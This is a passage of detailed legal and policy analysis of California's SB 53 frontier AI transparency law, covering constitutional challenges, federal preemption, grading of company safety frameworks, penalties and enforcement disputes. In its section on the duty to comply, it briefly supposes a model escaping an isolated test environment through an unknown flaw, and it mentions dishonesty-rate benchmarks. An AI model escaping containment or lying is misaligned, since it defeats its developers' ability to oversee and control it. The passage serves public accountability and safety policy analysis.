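*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) reached the opposite result. California had required social media platforms to report how their terms of service defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories (listed in full in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and found this requirement probably unconstitutional. A platform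 can hardly explain what it regards as hate speech without taking a political side. The court objected that companies had to restate their existing policies in the state's own categories, although California called the reports a transparency measure.

SB 53 also makes companies describe their policies under headings the state has chosen. The subject is less politically divisive than what counts as disinformation, because nobody defends biological attacks. But serious people disagree about whether a model could escape its developer's control, and a company might argue that the law makes it treat a speculative danger as real. California could answer that the company is free to write that it considers the danger remote.

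### Whether a framework states facts or opinions

The Ninth Circuit drew a more useful distinction on 9 November 2026, in a case about two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with over $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court let California require companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It found that SB 253's requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions was probably unconstitutional, as was all of SB 261.

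The court treated a company's own emissions as facts that matter to investors, and used intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the climate-risk reports were different because they required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. These were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win, and further appeals could change them.

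A safety framework contains statements of both fact and opinion. "Two employees must approve each transfer of model weights" is a fact about the company's own operations. So is "we hold back a model that gives users 10 extra correct steps", although choosing the number took judgement. "The remaining risk is acceptable" is an opinion. SB 53 mostly requires statements like the first two, since a developer has to describe its thresholds and safeguards but not defend them. An American law that copied the EU Code's requirement for justifications and forecasts would be easier to challenge. The transparency reports are also easier to challenge than the framework, because they summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, which are partly predictions about what strangers will do with a model.

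California will find it harder to show that safety frameworks are commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit compared emissions reports to product warnings for investors, but the Legislature passed SB 53 mainly to protect the public, most of whom will never buy shares in an AI company. The state could respond that customers and investors read the frameworks too. Judge Mark Bennett, who had joined the *X Corp.* opinion, rejected similar reasoning in his partial dissent in the climate case. He argued that information does not become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026).

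Evidence could also matter, because the majority relied on studies in which mandatory reporting cut companies' emissions by about 7% to 8%. Nobody has a comparable figure for safety frameworks, and getting one soon seems difficult because the catastrophes in question have not happened.

If a court applied strict scrutiny, California would easily show a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths, but it would have more trouble showing that it had no less restrictive way to pursue that interest. In the climate case, the court suggested that the state could encourage voluntary disclosure or regulate emissions directly. A developer could argue that most leading companies already published frameworks voluntarily, or that California could restrict dangerous models instead. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have imposed such restrictions, so it might have been safer from a free-speech challenge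 than the much lighter law that replaced it.

A court would probably uphold the duty to describe tests and safeguards, based on the reasoning in the climate case, but might reject a duty to publish anything that amounts to a forecast. SB 53 is severable, so a court can strike out one provision and leave the others in force.

### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The closest case now before the courts concerns another California law, AB 2013. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the law took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to post a "high-level summary", covering twelve topics, of the datasets behind their generative AI systems. xAI sued three days before the law took effect.

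In its suit over California's training data law, xAI makes every argument a developer might make against SB 53 except the one about federal power. It says forced disclosure destroys its property because its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that xAI also says the law compels it to speak, discriminates against its viewpoint, and is too vague for a company to know what to disclose.

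On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny. xAI appealed and wants strict scrutiny, while California wants a more lenient test than the judge used.

The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of xAI and cited the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on climate and drug prices. In the drug case, *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025), the court rejected both a speech claim and a property claim against an Oregon law. Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes, though, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies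 to reveal their training data?*, reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November.

AB 2013 has no clause allowing a developer to redact trade secrets. If one of the twelve topics required xAI to reveal a secret, the company would have to publish it or break the law. California's best reply is that a summary can be general enough to protect the secret. SB 53 lets a developer describe a topic and redact the sensitive part, so a victory for xAI on its property claim would do little to weaken that law. The vagueness argument is also specific to the wording of AB 2013, although SB 53's use of "approaches" and "extensively" might be challenged on similar grounds.

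A company's victory on free speech grounds would be much more serious, because redaction doesn't address an objection to speaking at all. Transformer warns that a broad ruling could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act together. Judges in New York and Illinois would certainly read the Ninth Circuit's rulings, although those rulings don't bind their courts.

A defeat for xAI would only partly help California defend a requirement to publish frameworks. A summary of training data records what a company has already done, and its readers include people deciding which product to use. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that such laws help users to make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens". Frameworks mostly inform people as citizens, so California would still have to argue separately that they are commercial speech.

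### The executive order and the Justice Department

Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law where the two conflict. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also cut off some federal broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The task force, which the Justice Department created in January, would argue that state laws conflict with existing federal rules, unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or are otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*.

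The order does not itself suspend any state law. As Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) points out, Congress expressly overrode state rules for airlines and car emissions but has passed nothing comparable for AI, so the task force has to win in court.

A challenge to SB 53 based on federal preemption or interstate commerce would be fairly weak. No federal statute forbids a developer to publish a framework, so a conflict with federal law is hard to find. The interstate commerce argument has been weaker since *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on pork from tightly confined pigs even though nearly all the farmers affected were in other states. The ban treated farmers inside and outside California alike, and SB 53 likewise treats developers the same wherever they are based.

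The federal government has so far targeted other kinds of state AI law. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, arguing that the law required discrimination by race and sex, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). That argument does not apply to safety frameworks. Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court had ruled on it. In a policy statement proposed in July and also aimed at laws like Colorado's, the Federal Trade Commission claims that federal law already overrides some state AI rules.

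But the White House does object to framework laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February it told Utah's Senate majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans. The bill, which used California's thresholds for compute and revenue, died in the Senate because of political pressure, without anyone having to prove it unlawful.

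### Congress and the position in December 2026

Congress could settle this by statute but has been reluctant to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban instead, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a freeze of that length.

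The more direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold the state laws use. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Publishing a framework clearly counts as risk transparency. A state might argue that a duty already in force is not "new", though "new" could also mean any duty beyond the federal ones.

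Then the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan outlined a rewrite that would make the federal law a minimum, so states could keep laws that protect the public more. By 1 December Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act stand until Congress acts or a court intervenes.

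A federal floor would create disputes because someone would have to decide which law is more protective. For example, the federal act might require a yearly audit but let developers send their frameworks to an agency in confidence, while California requires publication but no audit. If a court compared the laws as a whole, California might lose its publication rule. If it compared them duty by duty, developers would have to publish under state law and also pay for the federal audit.

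SB 53 lets developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal rule need not require reports to be sent to California. A developer that declares its intention to follow the designated rule complies with the state's reporting section by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it fails to meet that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

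The Legislature created no such option for the framework. Even if a federal agency adopted California's ten items word for word, a large frontier developer would still have to publish a framework under California law, though it could use the same document for both. If the agency accepted frameworks in confidence, the developer would still have to publish one in California unless Congress had overridden the state's law.

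## Judging whether a published framework is specific enough

Even if courts uphold the duty to publish, a framework helps hold a company to account only if the company could violate it. A sentence is specific enough if an outsider with access to the company's records could tell whether the company had done what it promised. Many sentences in current frameworks don't meet this standard, including some that sound strict.

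### Seven questions for one sentence

A reader can put these questions to any sentence that looks like a commitment:

1. Who has to act?
2. What event or result triggers the duty?
3. What must they do, or refrain from doing?
4. By what measure would anyone judge that they had done it?
5. By when?
6. Who may waive the duty, and on what grounds?
7. What evidence would show a breach?

The answers may be in the document's definitions, footnotes or appendices. For example, OpenAI writes in a footnote to its Preparedness Framework that if a model is below the High threshold, models OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from it will ordinarily need no extra safeguards.

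The verb in a commitment largely determines what the company must do. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies revise their frameworks, ranks verbs by strength. "Must", "will" and "commit to" are the strongest, along with plain statements of practice such as "we test every model". "Intend", "aim" and "expect" rank second, followed by "may", "could" and "consider", then "recommend" and "encourage".

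Zhu treats a list after "including" as part of the duty, but a list after "for example" or "such as" as an illustration. A company that promises to test for "risks including cyberattacks and loss of control" therefore breaks its promise if it skips the cyberattack tests. If it had written "such as", it could argue that it tested for other risks instead.

Some waivers depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to weigh how much risk a model added beyond what competitors had already released. Provisions like these can be precise, but a reader who misses them will think the promise is stronger than it is.

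For a reader with little time, the most useful question is what evidence could show a breach. If no log, test result or email could show that a developer had breached a sentence in its framework, the sentence only expresses an attitude. Sentences that pass this test can still be ambiguous. For example, OpenAI and its critics disagreed over what OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Three clauses from 2026

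Zhu quotes clauses from the 2026 versions of three companies' frameworks that show the range:

- Microsoft promises that "at least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion" of how to improve its framework.
- Meta promises to hold back any model that appears, in tests before mitigation, to be over its high-risk threshold, unless it has "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards can resist attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.
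- xAI writes that it decides whether the risks it has identified are acceptable by applying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that include "a margin of security".

| Question | Microsoft (strong) | Meta (middling) | xAI (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The company; no named person | The company | The company |
| What triggers the duty? | The calendar | Tests that suggest a high risk | Identifying a risk |
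| What must it do? | Hold a discussion | Withhold the model unless it has the evidence | Apply its criteria |
| By what measure? | Whether the discussion happened | "Strong" evidence, with no definition | None in the clause |
| By when? | Within twelve months | Before external release | No date |
| Who may waive it? | Nobody | Nobody, but Meta judges the evidence | Nobody, but xAI chooses the criteria |
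| What would show a breach? | A year with no record of a discussion | A release after a high result, with no further tests of the safeguards | Proof that xAI had applied no criteria at all |

Microsoft's clause is the clearest, but it matters least, because a yearly discussion will not stop a dangerous release. Specific wording makes a breach easier to detect, but it does not make the promise more protective. Until June 2026, for example, xAI's criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty benchmark. An outsider could check that, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The criteria that replaced it may well be stricter, but a reader cannot tell from the new clause.

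Meta's clause is the most valuable of the three because it governs a release. It works well in extreme cases, such as a release with no further testing. But suppose testers try 1,000 attacks on the safeguards and 20 succeed. Meta and a critic could disagree about whether that is strong evidence of safety, and the clause gives no way to settle the disagreement. A maximum success rate would fix this. Meta's previous framework was easier to check on this point because its listed measure for high-risk models was "Do not release". Meta's change log records that this became "Deploy with mitigations".

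### What the grading studies found

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed seven criteria for judging frameworks, each graded from A to F. Only four companies had published a framework by then, and the paper did not grade those frameworks.

The most detailed assessment so far is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk, with equal weight for each area. Companies earned fewer points for tentative wording such as "we may consider" than for commitments such as "we will". Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others reviewed them.

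Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But every company scored below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could verify, how much risk it would accept. Companies usually describe the steps of a decision without saying what result would change it.

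Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, against a deliberately aspirational standard, and gave no credit for unwritten internal practices, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is careless. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, so a company could earn points for a clear threshold that was too high to identify a dangerous model. The scores also involve judgement, and the paper discloses that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

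In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined one framework much more strictly, asking what it demands, requests, encourages or merely allows. They found that it requests evaluations for a small minority of AI risks but does not demand any evaluations, and that it lets the chief executive alone decide to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities.

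Stelling and colleagues ranked OpenAI's policy second out of twelve, with a score of 33%. This is compatible with the result from Coggins and colleagues, because Stelling and colleagues gave partial credit for describing a process, while Coggins and colleagues looked for something that would force the company to follow it. The latter test is demanding, since most policies that leave the final decision to an executive would do badly on it. The conclusion Coggins and colleagues reached also does not apply to OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

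The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July, using evidence up to 3 June. One of its six areas covers frameworks, which it grades on four indicators. Five companies appear in both assessments.

| Company | Overall score, Stelling and colleagues | Grade for safety frameworks, Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
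| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The rankings differ only on Meta and Google DeepMind, and some of these companies revised their frameworks between the two assessments. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same difference with an earlier edition of the index. They attributed it to their focus on explicit commitments, which Google had weakened with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other assessments are also based on safety research and model cards.

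The index gives Mistral an F for its safety framework. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so the AI Office may have an unpublished framework from the company, which a public index cannot grade.

METR compares frameworks without grading them, and last updated its comparison in December 2025. It noted that xAI and Magic, unlike most other companies, relied heavily on numerical benchmarks. xAI dropped its MASK limit six months later, so even fewer companies may now rely heavily on such benchmarks.

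### Whether the law has made frameworks more specific

No published study appears to have graded the documents companies wrote for SB 53 or the EU Code against their voluntary policies. Zhu comes closest, tracing 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share was 78% in revisions published before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and 72% in later ones. Zhu does not claim the law caused the fall.

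The later figure includes Anthropic's February rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is not the company's legal framework. Without Anthropic, the share of changes that went the wrong way falls from 76% (66 of 87) in the earlier period to 60% (61 of 102) in the later one. This is weak evidence of improvement because each period has only five revisions and the mix of companies differs. OpenAI's 2025 revision, in which 30 of 32 changes went the wrong way, has no counterpart after January.

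A commitment can become weaker without becoming vaguer. Microsoft used to promise a discussion of its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to every twelve months, which is equally precise. In its change log, Microsoft attributed the change to aligning "with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code require a review every year, so the legal minimum seems to have led Microsoft to lower its standard.

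xAI's revisions to its framework are the nearest thing to a before-and-after test. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a document whose title used the law's term, "Frontier Artificial Intelligence". Zhu counted three stronger commitments, one weaker one and five new ones in that revision. In the next revision, in June 2026, Zhu counted ten stronger commitments, ten new ones, and 24 that were weakened or removed, including the MASK limit.

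The wording that replaced it closely follows the EU Code, whose Safety and Security chapter xAI has signed. The Code requires acceptance criteria and a safety margin, and xAI states in the clause that it applies both. A company can therefore use a rule's wording without telling the public how it complies, although xAI may have given the AI Office the details.

Anthropic's promises on security audits have become firmer but less detailed. In version 2.2 of its voluntary policy, the company undertook to "develop plans" for audits, which it expected to include independent checks of its risk assessments, sample-based tests of its controls and attacks by renowned experts. Its legal framework now states that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed". This describes a current practice instead of a plan, but it omits much of the earlier detail, and "regularly" could mean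 every month or every three years. Stelling and colleagues had both documents available and chose to grade the voluntary one because it was more comprehensive.

On this evidence, legal force has not made frameworks clearly more specific. It has led to firmer verbs and more text in some places, but not reliably to measures or dates.

Zhu's figures also have limits. No human besides Zhu coded the changes independently. Claude models, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding and the checks, though they agreed closely with one another on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. Zhu could not trace the changes in Anthropic's legal framework because Anthropic had removed the first three versions from the site that hosts it.

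Repeating the comparison requires the framework texts, because the companies' accounts of their changes are incomplete. In the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes, a reader could not fully identify 64% of material changes from the account. For 30%, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weaker commitments, compared with 52% of stronger ones.

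Saving a copy helps too, because a company can replace its framework without changing the version number, as Meta did in March 2025. The replacement dropped the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so it no longer covered models that only equal the most capable ones.

### Critics and defenders of discretion

Critics argue that a duty to follow a framework requires almost nothing of a company if the framework lets it do as it likes. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most companies' promises about pausing. OpenAI's policy makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk.

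Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that SB 53 itself provides only "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is necessary. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause.

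Defenders reply that the science of testing changes too fast for fixed numbers. A number chosen in 2024 may measure the wrong thing by 2026, and a company that must obey it could waste effort on an obsolete test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds common in aviation and nuclear power. Those industries had decades to develop theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has added that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

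In Stelling and colleagues' scoring, a company that combined its peers' best practices would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that good methods for setting thresholds may not exist yet.

Scientific uncertainty is a reasonable excuse for leaving a number out of a framework, but a poor one for leaving out a name or a date. In the same scores, the median for governance was 20%, even though companies could borrow risk committees, internal audits and named decision-makers from banks and power stations. In September 2025, Google DeepMind replaced the names of three councils in its framework with "appropriate governance function", a change that nothing in the science of testing required.

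Companies can also make precise commitments without predicting how the science will develop. Anthropic's old policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. The 2026 version has no such trigger, but it requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether the company meets that schedule. A company that wants to use a numerical threshold could give it an expiry date.

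### A choice between a precise clause and a vague one

The defenders also argue that if the state penalises companies for breaking precise promises, companies will make vague ones. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but reply that frameworks are supposed to do so.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two clauses:

The commitment "We finish our weapons tests at least 14 days before release" is precise, whereas "We test our models at appropriate points before release" is vague.

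It plans to follow the same schedule either way, and expects a 10% chance each year of finishing the tests late. If that happens, California's Attorney General has an 80% chance of proving a breach of the precise clause but only a 5% chance with the vague one. At the maximum penalty of $1 million, the expected costs are:

- precise clause: 0.10 × 0.80 × $1 million = $80,000 a year;
- vague clause: 0.10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $5,000 a year.

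The vague clause saves the company $75,000 a year, so the argument is right that there is an incentive to write vaguely. But that amount is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue. If a proven breach also cost $20 million in legal fees and lost contracts, the saving would rise to almost $1.6 million, enough for a legal department to care about.

These sums leave out any legal risk from vagueness itself. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year that a court finds the vague clause too vague to count as a description of the company's testing, and imposes the same $1 million penalty. The vague clause then costs $105,000 a year on average, more than the precise one. In this example, the precise clause is cheaper whenever the chance of such a finding is above 7.5%.

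That figure does not depend on the size of the penalty, as long as the penalty is the same for both kinds of violation. Raising fines therefore won't remove the incentive to draft vaguely, and will strengthen it if vague drafting still goes unpunished. A legislature that wants precise promises has to put developers at risk of a penalty for vague ones too. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" may do that, while California's wording, "approaches", probably leaves the risk low.

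But penalties cannot be the main reason frameworks are vague. The median score of 18% comes from frameworks that companies wrote when no state could fine them for a breach. Even if no law enforces it, a precise threshold can embarrass a company or delay a product. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities, and the final framework in August omitted those cyber thresholds.

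A developer can also limit its legal risk without becoming vague, by writing the exception into the clause:

> We finish our weapons tests at least 14 days before release. The chief risk officer may shorten this period to seven days if we publish the reason before release.

If the exception covered nine out of ten late tests, the chance of a breach would fall from 10% to 1% a year and the expected penalty from $80,000 to $8,000. That is only $3,000 more than under the vague clause, and the public would learn about every delay the company excused. Such an exception would suit short delays, such as the round of evaluations Anthropic finished three days late.

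## Holding a developer to what it published

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to comply with its published framework and prohibits it from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. California's Attorney General can enforce both rules. If the developer that promised to finish its weapons tests at least seven days before release finishes them only five days before, it has failed to comply with its framework. If it then tells the public that the tests finished on time, it has probably also broken the rule against false statements.

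### The duty to comply

A developer that skips a test promised in its framework violates SB 53 even if the model turns out to be harmless. Skipping the test by accident, for example through a scheduling error, also counts, because the California Legislature left out words such as "knowingly". The size of the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

Much of a typical framework describes what the company does without explicitly promising to do it, as in "Two employees approve each transfer of model weights." Because the company must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, a transfer that only one employee approved would probably be a violation. The Attorney General could not prove a violation of a statement so vague that no log or email could show it to be false.

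A company is harder to hold to its framework when it uses the safeguard it described and the safeguard fails. Suppose a company states in its framework that it tests its models in isolated environments, and a model finds an unknown flaw and gets out. The company can argue that it promised to use isolation, not that isolation would always work. It could not argue this if it had written "our models cannot reach the internet during tests".

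The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body. For instance, if a framework promised outside testing of every model, a federal contract for a classified model might excuse the developer from letting outsiders test that model.

### The ban on false statements

No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they implement or comply with their frameworks. The ban extends beyond official documents, so a blog post or an interview could violate it. So could a confidential summary of internal risks sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

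The defence for honest mistakes applies only if the company made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer announces that its filters stop 99% of expert attempts to get weapons help, because testers succeeded 10 times in 1,000 attempts. Outside researchers later succeed 10% of the time with a method nobody had thought of. The defence would probably work, because the developer reported what a decent test had found.

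It would fail if an employee had shown managers the new method a week before the announcement. It would probably also fail if the managers sincerely believed the 99% figure but had based it on a test of 20 attacks, even if the filters had blocked all 20. Filters that let through one attack in ten would still block all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so the result could not support the claim.

Opinions are harder to prove false than statements of fact. To judge a company's claim that a model's remaining risk is acceptable, a court might borrow the US Supreme Court's test from the securities case *Omnicare* (2015). Under that test, an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker does not hold it, or leaves out facts that undercut the basis a reasonable investor would assume it had. A company that called a risk acceptable after its own testers had objected in writing would be in some danger.

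The good-faith defence applies only to statements, so a company can be innocent of misleading the public and still liable for breaking its framework.

| What happened | Did the company break its framework? | Did it make a false statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finished too late, and the company reported this accurately | Yes | No |
| Tests finished too late, and the company knowingly reported that they were on time | Yes | Yes |
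| Tests finished too late, but the company relied on a faulty log that it had checked with care | Yes | Probably not |
| Tests finished on time, but the company knowingly exaggerated the results | No | Yes |

SB 53's penalty section covers only large frontier developers, so a frontier developer below the revenue threshold could lie about catastrophic risk, or publish no transparency report, without facing a penalty under the act. The Attorney General would have to use another law against it.

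### The transparency report as evidence

The simplest way to catch a breach is to compare the framework with a model's transparency report. For example, if the framework promises outside testing of every new model and the latest report shows that no outsiders were involved, anyone who reads both documents online can see the breach.

Other breaches remain hidden. The report must give the model's release date but not the test dates, so readers may not be able to tell that a test finished late. The company must describe the steps it took but doesn't have to disclose those it skipped. A report that omits a failed test could well be misleading, but the Attorney General would have to learn about the test before acting.

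A company that has missed its own deadline has a reason to hide it. By reporting the miss accurately, it admits one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. Filing a false report is a second violation and raises the maximum to $2 million, but the company pays only if someone finds out. If courts always imposed the maximum, lying would be cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery was below 50%. If courts fined a candid company only $100,000 but still fined a company caught lying $2 million, that threshold would fall to 5%. Courts have room to reward candour in this way because penalties depend on severity.

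Employees are the most likely to know about a skipped test. An employee who sues over retaliation must show, on the balance of probabilities, that reporting the problem contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

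A large developer must also let staff who handle critical safety incidents report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must send the person who reported a concern monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. Sharing the reports could weaken a later good-faith defence, because once the board has read that a test was skipped, the company will struggle to show that it reasonably believed otherwise.

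From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature a yearly report of anonymized, aggregated information about employee disclosures. Outsiders may learn from it that employees are complaining, but probably not which framework to examine.

### What a breach can cost

To collect a penalty under SB 53, California's Attorney General must win a civil case, which no one else can bring. From 2027, New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and $3 million for each later one. Illinois's attorney general will also enforce that state's law, but its framework duty does not begin until 2028.

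In Europe, the Commission can fine a provider directly, and the provider can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the largest possible penalties differ enormously:

| Regime | Maximum | Share of revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
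| New York, after a first violation | $3 million per violation | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| European Union | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the AI Act, but not for breaching the Code itself. If a signatory ignores a risk tier in its own framework, the Commission must show that it intentionally or negligently breached a legal duty, such as the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The departure from the framework would be useful evidence, because the signatory had told the AI Office that following it would keep the risks acceptable. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

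The maximum penalty in California is uncertain because SB 53 does not say what counts as one violation. Suppose one employee alone approves 40 transfers of model weights that each needed two approvals. The company would call this a single violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. The Attorney General could argue that each transfer was a separate violation, which would raise the maximum to $40 million.

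Even then, delay can be more expensive. If the company expects a new model to bring in $2 billion a year, each day is worth about $5.5 million, and waiting 14 days to finish the tests costs $77 million. The true cost may be much lower if customers buy later. A company that looked only at these sums would skip the tests and accept a $1 million penalty. It would do the same under the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of SB 53, but would run the tests if it thought the chance of a $600 million European fine was above 13%.

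Few companies are this calculating, and a developer publicly found to have broken its own safety rules might lose customers and staff. For the richest developers, California's penalty matters mainly because it comes with such a finding.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex accusation

Fortune (2026) reported in February 2026 that a watchdog group had publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The accusation came within six weeks of the act taking effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework (PF). An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the group's position and told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

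Altman had said that OpenAI put the model in the High category, so the group did not have to run tests to show that it belonged there. The dispute was over what the framework required OpenAI to do next. A threshold is of limited use to outsiders if they can see that a model has crossed it but cannot agree on what the developer must then do.

It also matters which document was OpenAI's legal framework in February. SB 53 had required one since 1 January, but OpenAI did not publish its Frontier Governance Framework (FGF) until 28 May, so the FGF could not excuse any earlier breach. If the PF was the only document on OpenAI's website in February that met the act's requirements, the company would have had to comply with it, even though it now treats the PF as separate from its legal framework.

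If the wording was ambiguous, a court might borrow a rule from contract law and interpret the wording against the party that wrote it. That seems fair for a document that a company drafts alone. OpenAI could reply that a state should not penalise anyone for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear, and courts tend to read laws that impose penalties narrowly.

OpenAI's denial was a statement about its compliance, so the ban on false statements covers it. Even if a court rejected OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company could defend the denial by showing that it had sincerely adopted a reasonable interpretation. It could not use that defence against a claim that it had released the model without safeguards the framework required.

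The watchdog could publish its accusation and send it to the Attorney General, but it could not seek the penalty itself.

### Four groups sue five developers

In the second week of November 2026, four private groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, a consumer protection statute that bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They want a court order, not damages.

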